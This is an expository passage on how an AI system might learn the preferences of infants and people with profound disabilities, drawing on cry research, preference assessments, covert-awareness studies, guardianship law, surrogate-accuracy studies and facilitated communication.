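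Other researchers have reported much higher scores. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *The significance of an infant's cry*, cite a study in which algorithms classified cries with 80.56 per cent accuracy and trained people with 33.09 per cent. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues give good reasons to distrust such figures. The usual collections of recordings are small, mix babies of very different ages, and often don't identify which baby is crying. In one commercial collection, other researchers found only 83 usable cries from 39 babies. Since cries reveal identity, a classifier can score well by recognising the baby. If most of the hunger cries in a collection come from one girl, it can label all her cries as hunger, but it will fail with the next baby.

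Pain is easier to detect. Corvin, Fauchon and colleagues (2024), in *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries*, recorded 22 two-month-olds while their parents bathed or dressed them and again while a doctor vaccinated them, so the cause of the second set of cries was known. The pain cries had a similar average pitch to the discomfort cries from bathing and dressing, but their pitch varied more widely and they sounded noisier. A classifier choosing among 18 babies identified the right one 42 per cent of the time from discomfort cries and 14 per cent from pain cries, where chance was about 6 per cent. Vaccination pain is sudden, though, and cries from an ear infection that builds up overnight may sound different.

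Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues did not measure distress in their own study, but they cite earlier experiments which found that cries become rougher as distress increases and that adults hear the difference. If those findings are right, a listener can tell from a cry roughly how distressed a baby is, but not what would help. That is still useful to a system deciding whether to wake the parents, who can then try milk, a clean nappy and company in turn.

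### Looking, sucking and reaching

Developmental psychologists also study infants' preferences by measuring where they look. Around 1960, Robert Fantz began showing babies two patterns side by side and timing how long they looked at each. The method works from birth and requires almost nothing of the baby. But babies look longer at things for several reasons, including that they are new or surprising. Psychologists use this to test whether a baby can tell two pictures apart. They show it one until it loses interest, then the other, and check whether it looks longer at the second. Researchers often call longer looking a "preference", but it is evidence of attention more than of liking. An AI system that confused the two might keep showing new pictures to a baby who was trying to fall asleep.

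Sucking gives better evidence, because the baby can use it to get something. In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave newborns a dummy that controlled a tape recorder. Some babies heard their mother's voice after longer pauses between bursts of sucking, and another woman's voice after shorter ones. For others, the rule was reversed. Most of the babies changed their pauses in whichever direction produced their mother's voice. They were less than three days old, and their behaviour showed a preference without an adult having to interpret their facial expressions. The study does not show that newborns think about their mother when they cannot hear her.

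From around five months, researchers can offer a baby two toys and see which one the baby reaches for. This looks so much like an adult's choice that it is easy to overinterpret. In a 2007 experiment, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character struggling up a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, which suggested an early preference for kindness. In a much larger replication by many laboratories, infants chose the helper only about half the time.

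Most of these experiments also record only a few choices from each baby and report results for the group, so a system can use them only as a prior for what another baby likes. Learning a particular baby's preferences requires testing that baby many times, as behaviour analysts do with disabled people.

### Testing what a person will work for

Behaviour analysts study how the consequences of an action affect whether people repeat it. They developed the stimulus preference assessment to find rewards for teaching people who could not say what they liked. *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* (Guérin, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2017) reports that early versions presented one item at a time and later ones two or more.

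1. The assessor presents one item or activity for a fixed time, or holds out two at once.
2. The assessor records whether the person approaches, by reaching, looking or smiling for example, or turns away.
3. After many presentations in varying order, the assessor ranks the items by how often the person approached them.
4. The assessor makes a highly ranked item the result of a simple action, such as pressing a switch, and checks whether the person now does it more often.

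The fourth step matters most. A woman may turn towards a loud toy because it startled her, but she is unlikely to keep pressing a switch to be startled again. If she presses it repeatedly for music, her effort shows that she wants the music. Whether to offer items singly or in pairs depends partly on the person. Offering pairs better predicts which items will work as rewards, because someone who likes everything still has to choose, but it is of little use with a person who can look in only one direction.

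Green, Reid and colleagues (1988), in *Identifying reinforcers for persons with profound handicaps*, assessed the preferences of seven people with profound and multiple disabilities by presenting items one at a time. The participants had clear preferences, which varied from person to person and did not match what staff believed they were. In later experiments, Green and others found that highly preferred items usually worked as rewards in teaching, that the rest did not, and that the preferences were likely to last. They also found that caregivers could sometimes improve the set of items to test. Caregivers may therefore be better at suggesting what someone might like than at ranking the suggestions.

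A study of three children at a school in Winnipeg shows how much a teacher's ranking of activities can differ from a child's own responses. In *Passive and Active Approach Responses in Preference Assessment for Children*, Spevack, Wright and colleagues (2008) chose 12 activities, presented each one ten times and gave the child up to a minute to respond. The children rarely or never reached for anything, so the ranking depended on passive approaches such as looking, turning towards the activity or smiling. The children's teacher, who had worked with them for three years on average, ranked the same activities. In the last column of the table, 1 would mean that her order matched the child's exactly, and 0 that the two were unrelated.

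| Child | Approached most often | Approached least often | Match with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy, 10 | Hand rub with talking (100%) | Warm facecloth; soap-scented candle (0%) | 0.05 |
| Girl, 9 | Musical toy; fan; *Lion King* music (50%) | Hand rub with talking (9%) | 0.32 |
| Boy, 5 | Green torch (82%) | Hand rub without talking (8%) | −0.08 |

The ten-year-old's favourite activity was the girl's least favourite. A system that started from what most children like would have served one of them badly, as would a teacher who gave all three children the same treat.

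The teacher may have been wrong, but so may the assessment. Two observers agreed almost perfectly about what the children did, but that doesn't establish what the behaviour meant. Nearly all the girl's approaches consisted of looking at or turning towards the activity, and she had cortical blindness, a loss of vision caused by damage to the brain. She might have turned towards the toy simply because it made a noise. The switch test supports the assessment, though. Over half an hour of testing for each activity, she pressed the switch about 13 times for the musical toy and 3 times for the hand rub.

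The five-year-old pressed about 7 times for the torch, his apparent favourite, and 8 times for the hand rub. Spevack and colleagues could not tell whether he enjoyed both activities or neither, because they did not count how often he pressed when nothing happened. The ten-year-old was not available for this test.

Carers identify preferences better when the person can talk, or once could. *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* describes four people whose carers mostly named the same favourites as they did. An assessment can still add to a person's own account. The activities that one of the four, Dorothy, preferred when tested included a puzzle, though neither she nor her carers had mentioned puzzles.

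Researchers have extended the method from objects to social interaction. Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, showed two autistic people pairs of pictures of different kinds of social interaction, then tested whether the kinds they chose worked as rewards for simple and complex tasks. Using pictures suits people who understand that a picture stands for something. Guérin and colleagues recommend checking for that ability first, and many people with PIMD would not pass the check.

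A preference assessment can compare only things that a person can experience during a test. The home system could use one to learn whether a man prefers music to silence, and a trial stay in each of two residential homes works on the same principle. An assessment can't determine whether someone should have a risky operation. But for things a person can try, it provides evidence about them that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them, which makes it the best model here for a machine that has to learn without words.

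### People who hardly move

The method works worst for the people who most need it. Ivancic and Bailey (1996), as summarised by Spevack and colleagues, compared five people with profound multiple disabilities who moved a great deal with ten who moved little. The first group moved in 99 per cent of the short intervals observed, and the second in 51 per cent.

| | Moved a great deal | Moved little |
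|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 5 | 10 |
| Assessment found a strong preference | 5 | 2 |
| The preferred item worked as a reward | 4 | 0 |

The people who moved little may have had few preferences. They may also have had preferences but been unable to perform the action or connect it with its result. Or they may have responded only after an assessor had removed the item. According to the abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research*, the two groups differed significantly in how quickly they responded and how much they moved.

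An earlier experiment by Spevack and others supports the explanation that the action was too difficult. Two children who moved little did not press a switch more often when they were rewarded with their favourite activities, but the same rewards did increase passive responses such as looking. An assessor who had tried only the switch would have concluded that nothing motivated these children. The five-year-old in Winnipeg moved in only 3 per cent of intervals, but he looked at or turned towards the green torch far more often than he responded to the hand rub.

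Better sensors could therefore help. An eye-tracker could keep music playing for as long as someone looked towards it, and a system could reliably wait two minutes for a response. But *Preferences and Reinforcers for Students With Profound Multiple Disabilities* (2001) reported limits to what existing procedures could identify, and its experiments changed both the format of the trials and the kinds of items. For some people, any test that relies on movement may fail. A system should record their preferences as unknown and continue to protect them from cold, hunger and pain.

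### Machines that learn from observers

Herbuela and colleagues at Ehime University in Japan trained software on how adults interpreted children's behaviour, rather than testing what each child would work for. They filmed 20 children aged 8 to 16 at one special school, most of them with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) and the others with severe or profound intellectual disabilities. An app recorded how caregivers interpreted each behaviour, along with the place, time and weather. Five experts then sorted the resulting 292 behaviours into seven categories, such as calling, showing interest, refusing and choosing.

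The software matched these categories 44 per cent of the time on average. Reducing the seven categories to two or three raised the match rate to 67 and 69 per cent. The two-way version separates a "response", which may not require the caregiver to do anything, from an "action", which leads the caregiver to act, for example by attending to a need. That could help a new member of staff decide when to go over to a child, but not work out what the child wanted. With seven categories, the software often misclassified physiological signals as responses to another person. The physiological category included thirst, tiredness and pain, so these are some of the most serious mistakes it could make.

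All these figures measure agreement with adults. The software learned to predict how caregivers and experts would interpret a child, and no separate test established what the child wanted. Suppose the adults are right about whether a behaviour calls for action 80 per cent of the time, and the software matches them 70 per cent of the time, both when they are right and when they are wrong. With two categories, the software is right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of the time. Even software that always matched the adults would be right only 80 per cent of the time, because it would copy their mistakes.

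The procedure also removed most signs of doubt. When the experts disagreed, they discussed the behaviours until they reached an acceptable level of agreement. The researchers dropped the category "unknown" because it had fewer than four examples, so the finished software had no category for behaviour whose meaning nobody knew. Such behaviour must be common among children whom even their teachers misjudge.

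Including the place, time and weather raised accuracy in the two-way version from about 62 to 72 per cent. This makes sense because caregivers use the same clues, but the added information may also have helped the software recognise a particular child or session, as a cry classifier can recognise a baby. The researchers apparently did not keep each child's behaviours together when dividing the data between training and testing. They did not analyse the children separately but say future work should, because the behaviours are so distinctive.

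Kartha, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting*, used labels that were easier to verify because they recorded what students did rather than what they meant. The study followed nine boys and young men with profound autism (autism with very high support needs) at a residential centre in New York State. In class, the students wore a wrist or ankle band that measured movement, skin temperature and skin conductance, which increases with sweating. Trained staff watched video of the students and marked every episode of aggression, self-injury or repetitive movement.

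The researchers used 110.7 hours of data to build a model that predicts such episodes ten minutes ahead. Its AUC was 0.78, meaning that it rates a random moment before an episode as riskier than a random other moment 78 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. They tested it on students whose data it had not trained on, a stricter test than the Ehime study seems to have used. The AUC for individual students ranged from 0.65 to 0.90.

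In a classroom, the model would miss nearly half of the moments that preceded an episode, and about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. When the researchers tested whether it could predict the type of behaviour, it identified only 2 per cent of the aggression and 1 per cent of the self-injury. It also failed on data from another group, who had worn a different device. More data may fix some of these problems, and the researchers are already collecting it.

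Even a perfect version would predict what staff want to prevent, which can differ from what the student wants. A boy may hit his head because his ear hurts, or rock because he enjoys it. Repetitive movement, such as rocking, was the most common behaviour in the data. A system rewarded for reducing the number of episodes could succeed by having teachers interrupt the rocking, while the earache went untreated. It would then take account of the boy only through what staff want to prevent.

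A ten-minute warning could still do the boy a lot of good if it prompted someone to look for a cause. The teacher could offer a drink, a quieter room or a break, and the system could record which of them settled him. It would then learn from the effect on him, as Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues did when they labelled a cry by what stopped it. Those labels would also be imperfect, but they would improve each time someone tried something different.

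### Awareness without visible behaviour

All these methods need some outward response. In 2006, Adrian Owen and others examined a young woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a brain injury. She was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. Each request increased blood flow in the same brain areas as in healthy volunteers. She had apparently understood the instructions and followed them without moving.

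Some people with brain injuries do not respond visibly to commands but do respond in their brain activity. Doctors call this cognitive motor dissociation, though the experts polled for *Consensus on covert awareness* preferred the term "covert awareness". Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for it in 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. They gave the patients commands and measured brain responses with a scanner, electrodes on the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who did not respond visibly, 60 (25 per cent) showed a response in the brain. About half of those 60 had already shown some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The rest had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state.

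A patient who fails the test may still be aware. Only 43 of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands passed, or 38 per cent. If the test also detects 38 per cent of covertly aware patients, the true proportion of unresponsive patients who are aware would be 0.25 ÷ 0.38, or about two-thirds. This is only a rough illustration, because covertly aware patients might find the tasks easier than patients who respond weakly at the bedside. The 25 per cent figure also may not apply to unresponsive patients in general. Rates at the six centres ranged from 2 to 45 per cent, and Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024) notes that many patients took part because their families had heard about the study. It adds that most centres cannot offer the test.

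A patient who lies still but can keep imagining a tennis match on request almost certainly has preferences, such as for company over an empty room. An observer who took the patient's stillness as a lack of preferences would be badly mistaken, and a system trained on that observer's notes would repeat the mistake. The same could happen with people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) who barely move.

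The comparison is limited because most of these patients had used language and formed considered preferences before their injuries, and Bodien and colleagues excluded people with earlier neurological disease. The results don't suggest that people with lifelong PIMD have hidden opinions about where to live. They also can't take the test in its present form because it begins with a spoken instruction, so failing it would not be evidence of what they feel.

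Pain is the most urgent case. *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients* reports that clinicians still underassess and often undertreat pain in people with disorders of consciousness. If a dentist finds an abscess in a woman who has never responded to anything, the dentist can reasonably assume it hurts and give her pain relief without waiting for her to show a preference.

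## What guardians can and cannot supply

A woman with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) can show her carers which songs she likes, but not whether to accept a risky spinal operation. A guardian, or proxy, has to make that decision for her (the ward), and an AI system that served her would probably get its idea of her wishes from the guardian too. Most guardians of infants are parents, as are many guardians of disabled adults. Lawyers have argued for two centuries about what a guardian should aim at, and there are now three competing standards.

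### Three standards for deciding

Under substituted judgement, a guardian decides as the ward would decide if able. The American judge Liacos (1977), in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, traces the doctrine to an English case of 1816, in which a court made a gift from the estate of a man who could not manage his own affairs, because he would have wanted to make it. The method works best when the ward once had views that the guardian knows, such as a father's hatred of hospitals. When nobody knows the ward's views, a guardian can attribute convenient ones to the ward. In 1969, a Kentucky court let surgeons transplant a kidney from a man who could not consent into his brother. The court reasoned that both brothers would benefit because of their relationship, and that the donor would therefore have agreed.

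Under the best-interests standard, a guardian chooses what is good for the ward, regardless of what the ward would have chosen. This is the main rule for children. Article 3 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in the decisions of courts, legislatures, public authorities and welfare institutions. Article 18 makes them the "basic concern" of parents. Children who can form views have a right to express them, and adults must give those views more weight as the children mature.

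In its general comment No. 14, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, says that babies have the same right as older children to have their best interests assessed, and that states must arrange for someone to represent them where appropriate. The committee also wants children's interests to have "a larger weight" than other people's, because children depend on adults and often have no voice. That goes further than full consideration, which gives equal interests equal weight. In the night-cry example with two parents and a lodger, answering only some cries won by 2.6 to 2.4. If the baby's interests had a weight of 1.3 instead of 1, answering every cry would win by 2.67 to 2.66.

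The same committee admits that "best interests" is flexible enough to abuse. Governments have used it to justify racist policies, and parents have used it to defend their own interests in custody disputes.

Disabled adults have had worse experiences with the best-interests rule, which is why the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish it for them. The committee's *General comment No. 1* (2014) argues that every adult, however limited their ability to reason, has legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises. It concludes that states must replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which helpers assist a disabled person to decide instead of deciding for them. If nobody can work out what the person wants after serious efforts, the helpers must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The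 committee keeps the best-interests rule for disabled children.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities later made the document's demands stricter by correcting one word. The original text said states should abolish systems that remove a person's legal capacity, appoint a decision-maker the person did not choose, and decide by objective best interests. The committee changed "and" to "or", so states should now abolish any system with even one of these features. Governments have been slow to comply. Recommendations collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025) show that the committee is still asking states to abolish guardianship and is concerned about how many disabled people in Finland have guardians.

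The committee is right about most disabled adults. Officials have put disabled people in institutions and had women sterilised, supposedly for their own good, despite objections that anyone could understand. The rule fits less well when a girl with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) turns eighteen. Her parents would then have to decide by what she wants instead of what is good for her, although nothing about her has changed.

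Skowron (2019) points out in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* that an actor has to know the script to interpret Hamlet, yet the committee requires helpers to interpret a person's will exactly when they cannot determine what it is. One solution, which Skowron takes from Anna Arstein-Kerslake and Eilionóir Flynn, is to infer the unknown preference from the person's wider values and desires. The woman's dislike of strange rooms and her pleasure in her father's company are both relevant to six weeks in hospital. They don't settle whether she should have the operation, so her helpers still have to decide what is good for her, even if the law calls this interpreting her will and preferences.

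Skowron also objects to equating the "best" interpretation with the truest one, because interpreting someone can change what they want. A carer who plays cello music to a man for the first time, to see whether he likes it, may create a preference he did not have, and a carer who keeps ignoring his refusals may teach him to stop refusing. Both carers could end up with an accurate account of his preferences. A preference-learning system could also change the preferences it records, and on a larger scale, so an accurate record is not enough to show that it has treated someone well.

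### Joseph Saikewicz and John Storar

Two American courts had to decide how substituted judgement applies to people who have never been competent, and they gave opposite answers.

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in Massachusetts institutions since 1923. He had an IQ of ten, communicated with gestures and grunts, and could not tell anyone whether he was in pain. In April 1976, doctors found that he had a fatal leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 per cent chance of a remission of two to thirteen months. It would also immediately make him very ill, and staff might have to restrain him during the infusions. Without it, he would probably die painlessly within weeks or months. His two sisters did not want to be involved. The court appointed a guardian ad litem, a temporary guardian for one case, who recommended against treatment. A judge agreed, the state's highest court upheld the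 order in July, and Saikewicz died in September.

Most people in Saikewicz's position who can choose do choose chemotherapy, and this was the best argument for giving it to him. Liacos, writing for the court, answered that those patients know why they are suffering and can hope for something from it. He thought it fairer to ask how many people would accept treatment if they knew only that strangers would take them somewhere unfamiliar, hurt them and perhaps tie them down, for a benefit they could not understand. An AI system that filled the gaps in Saikewicz's record with what most patients want would have given him chemotherapy.

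Liacos insisted that the test was still subjective. The right decision was the one Saikewicz would have made if he had been competent, "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". The imagined chooser therefore understands leukaemia and death, and also knows that he will not understand the treatment when it comes. But Saikewicz had never expressed a view about how many months of life were worth how much fear, so the court had to supply the chooser's values. It relied on his age, the side effects, the poor odds and the terror he would feel. These are reasons why treatment would have been bad for him, so the court made a humane best-interests decision but presented it as his own choice.

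The court did reject one of the trial judge's reasons, the quality of life Saikewicz could have after a remission. Liacos refused to let the value of a life depend on its quality and held that a longer life mattered as much for Saikewicz as for anyone else.

John Storar was 52, with a mental age of about 18 months, and had lived in a New York institution since he was five. His mother, a 77-year-old widow, visited him almost every day. By 1980 he had incurable bladder cancer and was losing blood, so he needed a transfusion of two units every 8 to 15 days. The transfusions gave him enough energy to feed himself, go for walks, run, and steal cigarette butts, which he tried to eat. He disliked the transfusions and needed a sedative before each one. In June his mother asked the staff to stop them. She wanted him to be comfortable and believed he would want the same, because he tried to avoid the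 transfusions. Two courts agreed with her. He died before New York's highest court reversed their decision in 1981.

Wachtler, who wrote the judgment, thought it unrealistic to ask what Storar would want if he were competent. An expert witness had compared this to asking, "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Because Storar was mentally an infant, the court applied the law on infants. Under that law, parents may choose between reasonable treatments but may not refuse one that a child needs to stay alive. The transfusions would not cure his cancer, but they would stop him bleeding to death, much as food stops a cancer patient starving.

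The court decided a second case the same day. Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, was in a vegetative state after his heart stopped during a hernia operation. Years earlier, when his community was discussing a famous similar case, he had said he would not want a respirator. He repeated this two months before entering hospital. The court held that this was clear and convincing evidence of his wishes, and that doctors could remove the respirator.

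Wachtler's snow question is a better guide than the Massachusetts test because it shows that there is no hidden choice to discover. However, the law on infants that he applied is stricter with guardians. According to a later decision published by the New York State courts, families of people who had once been competent could have life support withdrawn if they proved that the patient would have wanted it, whereas the court had denied Storar's mother the same request. Wachtler left some room for harder cases by relying partly on evidence that the transfusions did not cause Storar excessive pain, and by confining the decision to the circumstances of the case. New York's legislature later let guardians of people with intellectual disabilities make some of these decisions. In *Matter of Stevens* (2007), a mother and stepfather applied for that power over Natalie Stevens, and the application was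 contested.

The two courts disagreed more about theory than about what was good for the patients. Chemotherapy would have frightened and hurt Saikewicz for an uncertain few months, while transfusions let Storar continue most of what he enjoyed with only a modest burden. Someone who ignored substituted judgement and considered only how each man's remaining time would go might well have reached the same two results.

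### How accurately surrogates predict

Researchers have tested how well guardians make substituted judgements, at least for patients who can answer questions. They describe a situation to a patient, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask which treatments the patient would want. They then ask a relative or other surrogate to predict the answers. David Shalowitz and others combined 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

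Choosing the surrogate more carefully doesn't seem to help. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate in the review than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. *I Wish I Knew* adds that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. A system that treated confidence as a sign of accuracy would therefore rely on the wrong reports.

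A raw percentage can also flatter surrogates. Another study with the same title as the review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about imaginary strokes and found 76.5 per cent agreement overall. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a machine that always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

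κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5 per cent of the time, and they agreed in 96 per cent of cases. If their answers had been unrelated, they would still have agreed in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1 per cent, of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.96 − 0.951) / 0.049, or about 0.18. In another scenario it was slightly below zero. These surrogates mostly knew what people in general want, but little about how the patient they answered for differed.

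Dementia makes the question more urgent, because relatives will soon have to decide. A review of such studies, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found agreement ranging from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. Harrison Dening, King and colleagues (2016), in *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, interviewed 60 people in England with early dementia, all still able to decide for themselves, and a carer for each. The carers' accuracy ranged from 71 per cent, for antibiotics in the person's present health, down to 20 per cent, for tube feeding. These scores understate how well the carers did. On a plain yes or no to antibiotics, carers and patients must have agreed at least 93 per cent of the time, because about 98 per cent of the patients wanted them and carers predicted this for 95 per cent of the patients. The lower figures probably count only exact matches on a more detailed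 scale of answers. The carers had known most of these people for decades, and neither the quality of the relationship nor the strain of caring made a measurable difference to their accuracy.

No study can produce a score like these for Saikewicz's guardian. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the patient's own answers, and Saikewicz had no answers, so his guardian's accuracy was undefined rather than just unknown. Even for ordinary patients, researchers can check predictions only against what healthy people say about imaginary illnesses, since nobody can ask an unconscious patient what they want now.

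Guardians of never-competent people can still be right or wrong about smaller things. Researchers can check a mother's claim that her son prefers the fan to the radio by letting him operate a switch. The Winnipeg study showed that an experienced teacher's ranking can be far from a child's own responses. A system could keep a record of such checks for each guardian. A good record on fans and radios would justify trusting the mother about her son's comfort in hospital, but it would be very little evidence about whether she was right to refuse surgery.

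### What else goes into a guardian's report

Guardians do not decide solely by what the ward would want. In a survey of mainly white, educated American women cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative*, 78 per cent of surrogates gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. That may be an advantage for people who have never been competent, since they have no considered preferences to neglect. The guardian's own wishes are a bigger problem. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors may have come from a different attitude to risk rather than selfishness.

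A simple model treats a guardian's report as a mixture. Let W be how much the ward gains from some change, G how much the guardian gains, and a the share of attention the guardian gives to the ward. The report is then:

R = aW + (1 − a)G

Suppose a day centre with a warm pool would improve a disabled woman's life by 0.4, but her father would have to give up his job to drive her there, which would make his own life worse by 1.0. If he has to tell the system whether the centre would be good for her, his answer depends on how well he can separate her gain from his loss.

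| Weight on the daughter | Father's report |
|---|---|
| 100% | +0.40 |
| 90% | +0.26 |
| 80% | +0.12 |
| 70% | −0.02 |
| 50% | −0.30 |

If a father gives his daughter 70 per cent of the weight, which is devoted by most standards, his report is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.02. The system would record that she is slightly better off without the pool, when she is actually better off with it. With these numbers, the report has the right sign only if he gives her more than about 71 per cent of the weight.

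He may still be right to refuse. His loss is real, and if the system counts both of them equally, the total is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. But mixing the two interests in the report causes harm later, because it hides the fact that someone else could give her what she wants. Suppose the council could provide a driver, at a loss to other people of 0.2, so that the father kept his job. The true total would be 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, and the council should send one. A system that had stored −0.02 as the daughter's interest would calculate −0.22 and never suggest it.

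If the system knew the father's loss and the weight a he gives his daughter, it could calculate her gain as W = (R − (1 − a)G) / a, but it will rarely know a. If it assumed that a was 0.9, it would estimate her gain at about 0.09, less than a quarter of the true figure, and would still not send the driver. Collecting reports from thousands of parents doesn't solve this. Random mistakes cancel out in a large sample, but parents who lose sleep or income in the same way will err in the same direction.

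A system could avoid some of this by asking better questions. It could ask the father how the change would affect him and record that under his name, then ask separately what his daughter does in warm water, which he is well placed to describe. If it asked only what she would want, he could easily mix the two in his answer.

### Extra votes for parents

Some political theorists would address children's lack of influence by giving their parents more. In *A Case for Thinking of the Children*, Barta (2024) imagines an island with four inhabitants: Adam, Eve, their young son Seth, and Narcissus, who cares only about himself. If only adults vote, there are three votes for four people's interests. Seth gets his fair share only if each adult gives him a quarter of a vote. If Adam and Eve do this and Narcissus refuses, Narcissus gains from their generosity, because he keeps a whole vote while each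 parent has three-quarters and Seth has half.

Barta's alternative gives Seth a vote and lets Eve cast it when he cannot, so she can support her son without giving up anything of her own. Barta estimates that children have about a quarter of all human interests, taking childhood as 18 years of a 72-year life, so the change could shift a lot of power.

This is indirect counting with a correction, because an extra vote reduces how often parents have to choose between their own interests and the child's. But nothing ensures that Eve uses Seth's vote for Seth. Barta replies that even if she uses both votes for herself, Seth does no worse than in the worst case under the old system, where nobody votes for him. That comparison is too favorable because it changes how the other adults behave. Suppose Adam always votes for Seth's interests, Eve always votes against them, and Narcissus abstains. The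 result is a tie if each adult has one vote, but Seth loses two to one if Eve also casts his.

Barta's better argument is that most parents are closer to their children's interests than a random voter is, and that courts can remove the worst ones. He also doubts that anyone would have children to gain votes, since a child costs far more than a vote is worth. But a child whose parent is an exception is still poorly represented, and an AI system can't wait for a court to remove that parent.

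For an AI system, an extra vote would mean letting a parent rate each option twice, once for themselves and once for the child. The father in the pool example would rate against the pool both times, so he would have twice the influence and his daughter would still have none. The idea also has to cover disabled adults. Barta can say that a child will eventually take over the vote, but somebody would hold the proxy of a woman with PIMD for her whole life.

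### Independent advocates

In the mixture model, a report always has the right sign when G is zero, so it makes sense to ask somebody who has nothing to gain or lose. The law provides such people in some cases. Saikewicz's guardian ad litem had no connection with the institution where Saikewicz lived. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides an independent advocate for people who lack capacity, have no suitable family or friends to consult, and face serious medical treatment or a long-term move. The advocate meets the person, reads the records and can challenge a decision, but does not make it.

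The UN disability committee similarly requires that other people be able to challenge a supporter who they believe is ignoring the person's will. It also requires states to guard against undue influence, which it identifies by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation in the interaction between the supporter and the person. These signs are harder to see when the person shows fear through a slight change in muscle tone.

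An advocate has the right motives but usually knows the person much less well. An advocate who spends two afternoons with a man may miss that he holds his breath when he is frightened, which his mother noticed thirty years ago. The sensible arrangement is for the mother to explain what his signals mean and for the advocate to check the conclusions drawn from them. An AI system could help by storing his behaviour, his mother's interpretation and her own interests separately, and alerting the advocate when they conflict. If the company that sells the system also pays the advocate, G is no longer zero.

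### Facilitated communication

Honest guardians can also mistake their own thoughts for someone else's. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person types. The method spread in the United States around 1990, after the educator Douglas Biklen brought it from Australia. People who had never spoken seemed to type sentences, schoolwork and poetry, and parents read for the first time that their children loved them.

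Controlled tests showed that the facilitators were doing the writing. In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and others tested 12 autistic people and nine facilitators in New York State. Each autistic person and their facilitator saw a picture of an everyday object, and neither could see the other's. When the pictures were the same, the typed answer was often right. When they differed, nobody typed the name of the object the autistic person had seen, and some answers named the facilitator's object. Other controlled tests gave much the same result.

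In facilitated communication, the facilitators were moving the other person's hand without noticing, as people do with a Ouija board. Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, helped a teenager called Betsy Wheaton to type accusations of sexual abuse against her family, and the authorities took Betsy from her home. In a test before the case was settled, Betsy saw a key, Boynton saw a cup, and the typed answer was "cup". Boynton gave up the method and later campaigned against it. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association now advises against using it, partly because it takes the place of methods that might let the person communicate independently.

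An AI system could repeat this mistake without touching anyone. Suppose a device watched a woman with PIMD and turned her movements into speech, so that a turn of the head became "I'd like to sit in the garden, please." A language model can produce a fluent sentence from any input, or even with no input. Her family would hear a likeable, consistent person and strongly want to believe in her.

The company could adapt the picture test to check whether the sentences are hers. It could play music or silence through her headphones at random, without letting the device or the family know which she was hearing, and see whether the sentences changed to match. If they depended only on the time of day and on what her family had said in the room, they would not be hers. The test has to use something that only the woman knows, so it would work for sentences about music and discomfort but could never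 confirm one about surgery.

### Predicting patients' preferences with AI

If relatives are right only about two-thirds of the time, a computer might do better. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would use a survey of many people about the treatment they would want in various conditions, along with facts such as their age and sex. When a patient could no longer decide, the program would report what similar people had chosen. The idea had some support from a 2000 study, in which William Smucker and others found that assuming an elderly patient wanted what most patients wanted was as accurate as asking the patient's chosen surrogate.

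*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported using a program to predict the patient's preferences. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many of the surrogates wanted to keep control over how a prediction was used. They worried that hospitals or insurers might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the program would be biased against minorities.

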